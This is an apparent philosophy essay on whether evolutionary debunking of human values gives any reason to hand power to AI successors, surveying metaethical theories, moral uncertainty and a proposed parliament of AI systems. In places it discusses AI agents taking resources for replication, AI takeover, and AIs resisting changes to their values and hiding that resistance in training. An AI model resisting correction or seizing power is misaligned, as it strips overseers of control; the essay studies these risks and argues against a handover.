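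Even if universal benevolence survives every objection, it supports giving power to AIs only if they hold it and would act on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that if a principle is knowable by reason alone, rational beings will tend to converge on it. Very intelligent successors might then understand this principle better than we do, but if Dung is right, they might still not act on it.

This is a separate question from how much AIs matter, though the two are easily confused. If a trillion AI agents could suffer, an impartial person would have to count their suffering, whatever their values, but she wouldn't have to let them decide anything. Similarly, a baby's pain counts as much as an adult's, but nobody concludes that babies should make medical decisions.

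The critic might instead mean AIs that careful designers made impartial and that competition never altered. Her argument would then be a reason to prefer their judgement to that of people who care only about their own kind. But selection wouldn't have shaped these AIs' values, and the same argument would be a reason for people to become more impartial themselves.

Whether selective debunking favours human or AI values thus depends on whether it can discredit partiality without discrediting other values too. If Kahane is right, the same argument also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and neither side gains. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, one important human value survives, and agents shaped by competition are less likely than we are to share it. That gives humans a modest advantage, but it doesn't justify loyalty to the human species. Someone who relied on it could object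 that the agents would neglect everyone outside their own lineage, including other AIs, but not that they aren't human.

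## What "arbitrary" means, and what each theory of ethics concludes

People who think debunking discredits human values often call those values arbitrary. The word has at least four senses, and Anna's case seems strongest when she shifts from one to another.

Suppose some settlers draw their water from the east well because a horse happened to stop there. Their choice is *contingent*, since the horse could have stopped somewhere else. It is also *unjustified*, because they arrived this morning and nobody has tested the water. And it is *not uniquely correct*, because the north well is safe too. But none of this makes the east well *no better than the alternative* if the alternative is the west well, which contains arsenic.

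Values can be arbitrary in the same ways. Human kindness is contingent if we would have lacked it had our ancestors been different. It is unjustified if the debunking argument works and nothing else supports it. It is not uniquely correct if a society that puts honesty first and one that puts hospitality first could both live well. Even if kindness is arbitrary in all three ways, it could still be better than a devotion to making copies of oneself.

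Everyone agrees that the test of a well is whether its water makes people ill, but there is no agreed test for values. Anyone who says that one set of values is or isn't better than another therefore has to explain what would make it better. Theories of ethics explain this differently, so they have different implications for human values, for selected AI values, and for someone who prefers the human ones.

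### Truths we may be unable to find

A moral realist who accepts the debunking argument can't tell whether human values or the AI's values are better, though one set may be better regardless of what anyone thinks. If she prefers human values, she may be right, but only by luck. She has no better grounds for preferring the AI's values, so she has no reason to switch. How she should act under this uncertainty is a separate question.

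A realist can also think that more than one set of values is correct. Some realists hold that goodness is identical to a natural property, as water is to H2O. Street objects that another community might have used the word "good" for a different property, and that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would settle whose use was right. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* discusses a reply by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who asks why this should stop both communities from stating truths that don't depend on their attitudes. An Englishman who says football is a low-scoring game and an American who says it isn't can both be right, because they are talking about different games.

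If "good" meant different things to different speakers, as "football" does, humans and AI agents could both be right about goodness and still want the same power station. Learning this would give neither side a reason to start pursuing the other's kind of goodness.

### No moral truths at all

An error theorist thinks there are no moral facts, so no moral reason favours human values. But no moral reason favours the successors' values either, and none requires humans to give way to them, so the theory doesn't help Anna in the way she may expect. On this view, Dietrich's duty to become morally better, Page's complaint about speciesism and the belief that humanity has a right to the future are all mistakes.

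An error theorist can agree that nothing is morally forbidden and still question the conclusion some people draw from this, that we may as well let AIs replace us. If she wants her granddaughter to grow up, that gives her a reason to oppose the replacement, just as wanting to be on a train gives her a reason to catch it.

She can say this only if reasons based on what a person wants survive her error theory. Joyce, who is sceptical only about morality, thinks they do. The bleakest version of the debunking argument would discredit these reasons too. People find this frightening, but Kahane points out that if nothing matters, that fact doesn't matter either.

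### Values that bind those who hold them

Street's own view is stance-dependent, and she sketches a constructivist version of it. On this version, whether a person has a reason to do something depends on whether she would judge that she does once she had reached "reflective equilibrium", the state in which she has tested her evaluative judgements against one another until they fit together.

On Street's view, it doesn't matter how a person came by the judgements she started with. Street leaves that question to scientists and accepts whatever they find. She thinks nothing was valuable before there was life. Then some creatures began to value things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. On her account, breaking a bone is bad because selection led us to think it bad and because that judgement stands up to scrutiny from our other judgements.

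Debunking therefore has nothing to undermine here. Kahane thinks that debunkers in ethics often don't notice that they rely on what he calls objectivism, roughly the realist view applied to all values. If our deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth for them to track, so it makes no sense to complain that selection didn't aim at it. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody would try to debunk the rule against eating with your fingers by showing that a different history would have produced different manners, because the rules of etiquette would then have been different too.

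Kahane points out that, oddly, a philosopher who switched from a stance-dependent view of value to objectivism might also have to give up her Kantian ethics and become a utilitarian, because the debunking arguments against her intuitions would then apply to her. Bernard Williams rejected both objectivism and utilitarianism, so he had no reason to be impressed by Greene and Singer. Anna's complaint likewise makes sense only if she is a realist.

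Under constructivism, human values can still be mistaken. Street gives the example of a man who thinks he may treat people worse because they belong to another group. He is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive his own reflection. A woman who would dismiss the suffering of a conscious AI merely because it is an AI might be mistaken in the same way.

On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own attitudes, so humans may not all have the same reasons either. If Anna would still want AI successors to replace humanity after thorough reflection, she has a reason to want it, and no fact about human nature shows that she is wrong. But most people who reflected on their values would probably find that they cared a great deal about other people's children, and Anna may well be one of them.

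The same goes for AI agents that have evaluative attitudes. Street mentions the philosopher David Lewis's remark that if we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, there is a good sense in which we could truly have called them values. Agents that still cared only about replication after reflecting on it could truly say that they had reason to replicate, but not that we had reason to.

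Constructivism also leads to parity, but here neither history discredits any values. Each side's values give reasons to those who hold them, and in that sense each side is entitled to its own. This still isn't the levelling conclusion, because on Street's view nobody can stand outside both sets of values and call them equal. From a human standpoint, a life spent only on copying oneself is worth very little, and the agents may think much the same of our lives.

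### When the two sides conflict

Street's critics raise the case of an ideally coherent Caligula, who enjoys torturing people and whose values fit together so well that no amount of reflection would change them. Her view implies that he has reason to torture. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of her paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, she can reply that his having this reason doesn't mean we have it too. We may condemn him and would be within our rights to stop him.

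If AI agents wanted our power stations in order to run more copies of themselves, they would have reason to take the stations, and we would have reason to defend them. We could tell the agents that we don't share their reasons and will stop them if we can, but Caligula could tell us the same. On a view like Street's, there is no further fact about who ought to win. That may seem a poor answer to anyone who hoped that ethics would settle the dispute, although no argument would have persuaded Caligula anyway.

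Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that Street's theory is a kind of relativism and needs substantive assumptions about value that it claims to do without. Constructivism doesn't imply that each side ought to leave the other alone, though the charge of relativism makes some people think it does. Tolerance is itself a value, and under constructivism it binds only those who would keep it on reflection. Someone who values children's safety above tolerance has reason to interfere with a coherent Caligula, and AI agents that don't value tolerance have no reason to leave us alone unless doing so benefits them.

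Kantian constructivists think that reflection would lead every rational agent to the same basic moral requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Christine Korsgaard argues that people can't value anything without valuing their own capacity for rational choice, and that consistency requires them to value it in everyone else. On this view, a Mafioso fails as a rational agent because he can't justify what he does by principles that everyone could adopt.

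If Korsgaard is right, Caligula is making a mistake, and so are AI agents that would destroy other rational beings to make room for copies of themselves. Their history would not exempt them, because the requirement to respect rational beings comes from reasoning about what to do, which they do too. Korsgaard calls the capacity for rational choice "humanity", but a machine could have it, and we would then owe the machine the same respect. Her argument would therefore make it wrong for AI successors to destroy humans, but it would not give humans any special standing.

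Critics doubt the step from valuing things to valuing the capacity that makes valuing possible. Something can be necessary for a thing's value without being valuable itself. A cure is valuable only because there is a disease, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. Without that step, an agent that cared only about replication could be perfectly rational, and Street's conclusion about it would still hold.

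### Judging by present commitments

Expressivists think that a moral judgement primarily expresses an attitude, such as approval or a commitment to act in some way, and doesn't describe a moral fact. Allan Gibbard, one of the best known, holds that the biological function of such judgements is to govern our actions, beliefs and emotions.

Suppose an expressivist thinks that kindness is better than a devotion to replication. Anna asks whether she would think so if she had come out of a competition among AI agents, and the expressivist can admit that she wouldn't. But if Anna asks whether replication would then have been better, this is another moral question, which the expressivist answers with the attitudes she has now. She says that replication would have been no better, and that she would merely have come to admire something worthless. She can say this without claiming to see a moral fact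 that the agents have missed.

The expressivist can also criticize the agents' values more harshly than Street can. Street has to accept that replicators with coherent values have reason to replicate. The expressivist can say they have no good reason to, because she is expressing her own view about what is worth doing. An expressivist AI could likewise say that humans have no good reason to spend money on birthday parties.

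Here are the verdicts side by side, with "Humean constructivism" as the name for the view that Street defends.

| Theory | Human values | Selected AI values | A person who prefers human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, if debunking succeeds | May be true, but have no justification | May be true, but have no justification | May be right, but can't tell |
| Error theory | No moral reason favours them | No moral reason favours them | Has no moral reason to give way |
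| Humean constructivism | Give reasons to people who would keep them on reflection | Give reasons to agents that would keep them on reflection | Has reasons of her own |
| Kantian constructivism | Must meet a standard for all rational agents | Must meet the same standard | May keep what meets it, but can't favour her species as such |
| Expressivism | She assesses them by her own commitments | She assesses them by her own commitments | Can sincerely call human values better |

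Under each of these theories, the evolutionary origin of human values gives her no reason to replace them with selected AI values. This supports Ben's modest conclusion even if we don't know which theory is right.

### Whether stance-dependent views escape completely

Anna might hope to revive her complaint against people who hold a stance-dependent view. Dale and Saad give several reasons for doubting that such views are completely safe from debunking.

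According to one familiar objection, the belief that moral truths depend on our attitudes is itself open to debunking, because its defenders think it is true whatever anyone's attitudes are.

Street anticipated this objection in a note. She imagines an alien investigator whose evaluative judgements are entirely unlike ours but who arrives at her theory of value for the same reasons she did. If that is possible, the theory doesn't rest on our evolved evaluative judgements. An AI philosopher from a lineage devoted to replication could take the alien's place in this argument. However, Street assumes that the alien shares our standards of evidence. She thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about those standards, so she admits that a full answer would be more complicated.

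Another worry applies to expressivists such as Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, who want to keep ordinary, objective-sounding moral claims, like the claim that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it. Dale and Saad think that this leaves them open to debunking. Someone who talks like a realist can be asked, as realists are, how her attitudes came to match the moral truths, and she has to explain why that question isn't a problem for her.

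Debunking may succeed even by a person's own standards. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. On a constructivist view, her belief is true only if she would still hold it after reflecting with full information. Suppose certain facts about evolution would lead her to give it up. Then evidence for those facts is evidence against her belief, even though nothing independent of people's attitudes makes it false.

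Perhaps Anna would, on reflection, disown any value once she learned that it spread because it helped its owners compete. If so, debunking discredits her values even if constructivism is true. But she would then have to reject the values of AI agents produced by selection for the same reason, unless she objects only to competition among primates. Other people may care much less about where their values came from.

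Dale and Saad add that nobody should adopt a stance-dependent view merely because realism makes the alignment problem impossible to solve. An inconvenient theory can still be true. Facts about evolution can't settle by themselves which theory is true, either. Berker argues that even if evolution profoundly affected our evaluative judgements, we can for the most part conclude nothing from that about what ultimately makes things right or good.

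### A glorious accident

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that human kindness is both accidental and precious. They trace friendship to our ancestors' need for allies and romantic love to the way they mated. Aliens who were better at arithmetic when they first formed large groups might instead have evolved to care for relatives according to exactly how much ancestry they shared, and might never have developed a kindness that could extend to everyone.

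Yudkowsky and Soares think that accidents of culture also shaped human values. Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, helped to end slavery, and it may have spread partly because it moved Christians to send out missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have come to believe in the equal worth of all people by some other route, but they doubt it. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about anyone outside their own.

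They therefore don't expect an AI's training to produce sympathy by the shortcut that makes us wince at other people's injuries, since an AI doesn't start with a brain like ours. This is a prediction about what AIs will be like, and it would be alarming even if human values had no justification.

Their two claims are consistent, because "contingent" doesn't mean "no better than the alternative". Penicillin owes its discovery to some mould that drifted onto a dish, and it cures infections no less for that. But the judgement that kindness is precious is itself a human one, and we are glad to be kind partly because we descend from people who were. Darwin's bees would be equally glad to have killed their brothers. So our gladness is poor evidence that kindness is good whatever anyone thinks. If Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to claim that as well, they would face Street's question about coincidence.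 On her constructivism or on an expressivist view, they can simply mean what they say. (Some people would also keep human values out of attachment to what already exists, which is a separate reason and doesn't depend on the outcome of the debunking argument.)

They also answer the objection "Aligned to whom?", which holds that alignment is a meaningless idea because humans disagree about values. They reply that most people would press a button marked "not everyone dies". Perhaps no set of human values is uniquely correct, but it doesn't follow that all outcomes are equally good when nearly everyone ranks the same outcome last.

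Yudkowsky asked in an older blog post whether the bedrock of morality is arbitrary. *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, a discussion thread on the website LessWrong, compares human morality with the values of imaginary creatures who care above all about making piles with a prime number of pebbles. One commenter thinks that the creatures aren't doing morality at all, just as someone who watches sheep go into a fold and recites "one, two, seventeen, six" isn't counting at all, even by some other standard. Morality, the commenter says, is about certain truths concerning well-being and cooperation, and piles of pebbles have nothing to do with those.

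This shows at most who is entitled to the word "morality". The pebble-pilers could give up the word and keep piling. The commenter adds that morality is also "a Good Move", because cooperation helps those who practise it, while prime-numbered piles help no one. But selection favours values for exactly this usefulness to those who hold them, and a lineage of AI agents devoted to replication might do even better on that test than we do.

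### How human values treat other values

If each side has to deal with the other according to its own values, humans need to know what their values imply about agents that don't share them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this question in *Being nicer than Clippy*, where Clippy is the paperclip-making superintelligence. He points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would want to use our bodies as raw material, much as Clippy would, because the matter in them could produce more pleasure in some other form. Most people are nicer than that and give some weight to what others want simply because the others want it.

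Someone who worries that her own values are arbitrary might let everybody's preferences count equally, to avoid imposing her own values. Carlsmith thinks this fails because it would give weight to the sadist's wish to torture and the paperclip-maker's wish for paperclips, and because it has trouble with the preferences of people who don't yet exist. He does see the appeal, since a compromise among all wills can seem to restore the objectivity that realism promised.

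He imagines a human sect whose members mostly want to make paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they keep the paperclips in neat boxes in their garages. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, as stamp collecting would be. He then supposes that they are also cleverer and more productive than everyone else, and that by entirely fair means they come to own most of the resources within humanity's reach. Everyone else still has plenty of room to live as they like, but most of the galaxies become paperclips.

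Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from an AI killing everyone and taking what they had. People may use force to defend themselves against a murderer. They may compete with the paperclip-makers for unclaimed territory, but they may not attack them just for wanting paperclips. He infers that if we come to share the world with AIs that matter morally, a difference in values alone is not enough reason to deny them all influence over society. He would not extend this tolerance to AIs that wanted to enslave or torture anyone.

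Anna might welcome this, because it gives humans a reason to make some room for AI successors. But the reason comes from the human values she dismissed as an accident, and it is a reason to share the world, not to leave it. It also depends on how the AIs behave. If Hendrycks is right about what competition would favour, the agents it selected would respect other people's boundaries only as long as doing so benefited them, and Carlsmith expects a liberal society to need force against those who won't keep its terms.

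Carlsmith admits that his kind of niceness is not a neutral arbiter, and that working out its limits depends on values that not every agent shares. Some agents might share enough of those values to reach a settlement with us, for instance because they had learned them from human writing or found that dealing honestly served their goals. An agent that cared only about replication could understand his whole argument without finding in it any reason to hold back. Humans who accept the argument would still have reason to treat peaceful AIs decently and to resist that agent.

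## Choosing when both sets of values are in doubt

Suppose a minister has to decide whether AI successors should take over running her country. Reading the debunking arguments has lowered her trust in human values without raising her trust in the successors' values. She still has to decide, because leaving things as they are is also a decision.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, think that debunking should lower a person's confidence in a moral view, but never to zero. Zero confidence would mean that no future evidence could support the view, and debunking arguments don't rule out such evidence. Nobody should be certain that a debunking argument is sound, either, since philosophers dispute its principles about evidence, its assumptions about moral truth and its biological claims.

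### How far the odds fall

Suppose the minister used to be 80 per cent confident, odds of 4 to 1, that human values are nearer the moral truth than the successors' values are. (These odds are meaningful only if there is a moral truth.) If she started from even odds, her reasons together multiplied them by 4. If those reasons were all moral intuitions, and debunking cancels them, she is back to even odds.

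But perhaps intuition supplied only a factor of 2, and the other factor of 2 came from elsewhere. For example, she might think that thousands of years of open argument have weeded out some human errors, while the successors' competition left them no time for argument. Cancelling the intuitions then leaves her at 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. So debunking both sets of intuitions equally need not leave her equally confident in both sets of values. If she also had equally strong grounds for thinking that the successors reason better about ethics than we do, the odds would return to 1 to 1.

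Her confidence should also reflect her doubts about the debunking argument. Suppose it would fall to 50 per cent if the argument were sound and stay at 80 per cent if it weren't. If she gives the argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound, her confidence should be halfway between the two, at 65 per cent.

Debunking might also make her suspect that nothing matters. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this suspicion often doesn't change what a person should do. In their example, a woman can electrocute one person to stop a villain from electrocuting two others. A utilitarian would do it, and a believer in rights would refuse. The woman is 70 per cent sure of utilitarianism and 30 per cent sure of the rights view, and on each theory the better act scores 25 and the worse one 5. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, electrocuting one person scores 19 and refusing scores 11.

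A debunking argument then lowers her confidence that pain is bad to 30 per cent. If pain doesn't matter, both acts score 15, so the averages become 16.2 and 13.8. The gap is smaller, but the same act still scores higher, as it would at any confidence above zero. However, this holds only if both theories rate the acts equally when pain doesn't matter. If electrocuting people without their consent violates their rights even when it does them no harm, enough doubt about pain will make refusing score higher.

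The minister can likewise ignore the possibility that nothing matters, because it gives her no reason to prefer one future to another. But if she came to doubt that welfare matters and still thought it wrong to give people new rulers without their consent, her doubt would count against handing over power.

### Handing over now or waiting

Suppose one set of values would lead to a future worth 100 and the other to a future worth 0, and the minister thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Handing over now is worth 50 on average. She could instead wait while people study the question. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 5, because it delays any benefits the successors would bring, but it raises her chance of choosing correctly to 80 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 on average.

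If debunking is so complete that nobody can learn anything about which values are better, her chance of choosing rightly stays at 50 per cent however long she waits. Waiting is then worth 45, so she does better to choose at once. But this doesn't favour the successors, because committing permanently to human values is worth 50, the same as committing to the successors. She can also hardly be certain that study would be useless. If there is a chance q that it would help, waiting is worth 45 + 30q, which is more than 50 whenever q is more than one in six.

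Debunking can make waiting more attractive. At odds of 4 to 1 in favour of human values, the minister would choose them and expect 80. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to her, because even a result favouring the successors would only bring her to even odds. If debunking had already brought her to even odds, the same study would be worth 30.

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, shows that moral information is worth nothing to someone whose choice it can't change. In one example, the head of a foundation plans to spend $10 million fighting malaria. She is 99 per cent sure that the living conditions of hens don't matter morally, but if they do, helping hens would do far more good. The book calculates that she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn the answer for certain, and about $2.3 million for an answer that is right 90 per cent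 of the time. She should pay nothing for one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because she would fight malaria whatever it was. So to show that moral inquiry is pointless, a debunker has to show that it is too unreliable to change anyone's choice, not just that it is unreliable.

The minister's example uses illustrative numbers to value both futures on one scale. But if replication is the highest good, a galaxy full of copies might be worth vastly more than anything humans care about, and there is no agreed way to measure how much more.

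### Rules for moral uncertainty

Dale and Saad discuss several rules for deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is true. According to externalism, what you should do doesn't depend on your beliefs or evidence. The minister should therefore follow whichever values are in fact nearer the truth, human or the successors', even after debunking has removed her grounds for favoring the human ones. She can't tell which are nearer, so the rule doesn't help her decide, and Dale and Saad object that evidence should guide action.

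My Favorite Theory is the rule that you follow the theory you find most credible. At odds of 2 to 1 the minister would follow human values, just as she did at 4 to 1, and at even odds she would have no favourite. Debunking therefore matters under this rule only if it changes which theory she finds most credible.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the verdict also depends on how you count theories. Suppose the minister is 67 per cent sure of human values but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of human morality. Each version gets less than 7 per cent, so the view that only replication matters, at 33 per cent, becomes her favourite.

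Dale and Saad mainly object that both rules ignore the stakes. Someone who followed her favourite theory would accept a future that is terrible by every other theory for a tiny improvement by her own. If her favourite theory ranked two options equally, she could even pick the one that every other theory ranks lower.

Meta-decision theory avoids these problems by treating moral uncertainty like any other kind. You work out how good each option would be on each theory, then weight the results by your confidence in that theory, as in the waiting example. Even if you are equally confident in both theories, one option can still be better, because more may be at stake on one theory than on the other.

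Dale and Saad object to this approach because value is hard to compare across theories. Suppose the minister gives a one-in-a-million chance to the view that every copy of an agent matters as much as a human life, and the successors could make ten trillion copies. In her calculation, the copies count for as much as ten million human lives, even if she thinks the view is silly. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. You can prevent it by scoring the best available outcome on each theory as 100 and the worst as 0, as the waiting example in effect does. But Newberry and Ord warn that such methods can conflict with other principles of rational choice.

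Bostrom (2009), who was working on the problem with Ord, proposed "a kind of metaphor" in which each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to your confidence in it. You then do what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. At odds of 2 to 1 in their favour, human values would have two thirds of the seats. Delegates for replication might give up any claim to the Earth in return for some distant stars. Nobody has to compare value across theories, because a theory's seats depend only on your confidence in it. But Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament's choices can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

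### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of real AI systems. Its members would differ in their training, their moral outlooks and their views about moral truth. Only the parliament as a whole would have power, and it would act only when most or all members agreed. Humans could replace members, and might keep a veto. Dale and Saad conjecture that a debunking argument that convinces one member will usually fail to convince another, so that the parliament does nothing and people have time to correct any mistake.

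They would rather an AI change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while even a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

One proposed test is to fine-tune three copies of a language model to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved without regard to any moral truth. The three models would then vote, as a parliament, on whether to kill one person in exchange for a slightly bigger budget, without being told that the person doesn't exist. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

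If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of voting for the killing, all three would do so once in a thousand trials. But copies of one model may well share their mistakes, and the chance of all three voting for it could then be close to one in ten. Dale and Saad also worry that members who debate one another might fall into groupthink or collude.

If debunking has discredited both human and AI values, such a parliament would presumably neither hand power to successors nor fix human values for good, because its members wouldn't agree on either. This would leave power with whoever has it now, so the outcome isn't neutral. Dale and Saad defend it by arguing that people can usually correct a failure to act. They accept that the proposal is much less appealing where even a short delay is dangerous, as in combat or on a motorway, and that a large parliament that needed unanimity might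 hardly ever act. They say it would largely take experiments to find out whether the approach works against anything besides debunking arguments.

### Deferring, imposing and keeping the choice open

In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro, 2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

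Some people who reject a handover to AI might want to build human values into it permanently. Others might only want to keep the power to decide later, though they are easily mistaken for the first group.

The modest conclusion is that the evolutionary origin of human values is no reason to defer to selected AI values. This removes one argument for deferring, but it doesn't support imposing human values. Even the levelling conclusion, that neither set of values is preferable, would give the minister no reason to defer rather than impose human values.

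Debunking counts against imposing human values permanently, because the less sure we are of our values, the worse it is to be unable to change them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that nobody can specify everything people value at any one time. In its example, an AI system built in 2026 gives too little weight to the possibility that digital minds are sentient. If people come to see this possibility as crucial by 2050, such systems may be too entrenched to change. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) likewise warns that fixed objectives could lock in today's moral limitations. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if everyone agreed on a moral system tomorrow, we wouldn't want to hardcode it into AIs.

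*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes a way to keep the choice open. AI would protect the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs in order to continue, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to everyone who matters morally now. It would not be given a final account of the good or made unconditionally obedient to anyone. It would spread its confidence over many value systems and change that spread only as much as new moral evidence required. A thorough debunker will ask what could count as moral evidence. If nothing could, the AI's confidence would never shift, and the minister would be back in the case where waiting is worth 45.

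Keeping the choice open may also be technically hard. Dale and Saad point out that an AI with almost any values has a reason to stop people from changing them, and that punishing resistance during training may only teach the AI to hide it.

The minister also needs the power to refuse a handover while she waits. To the successors, her refusal may look much like imposing human values, but she can refuse this year and agree next year, whereas agents that competition had selected for acquiring power would be unlikely to give it back. An agent certain that replication is the highest good would count every year of waiting as a loss. But if debunking made it doubt its own values, it would have the same reason to wait as she does.
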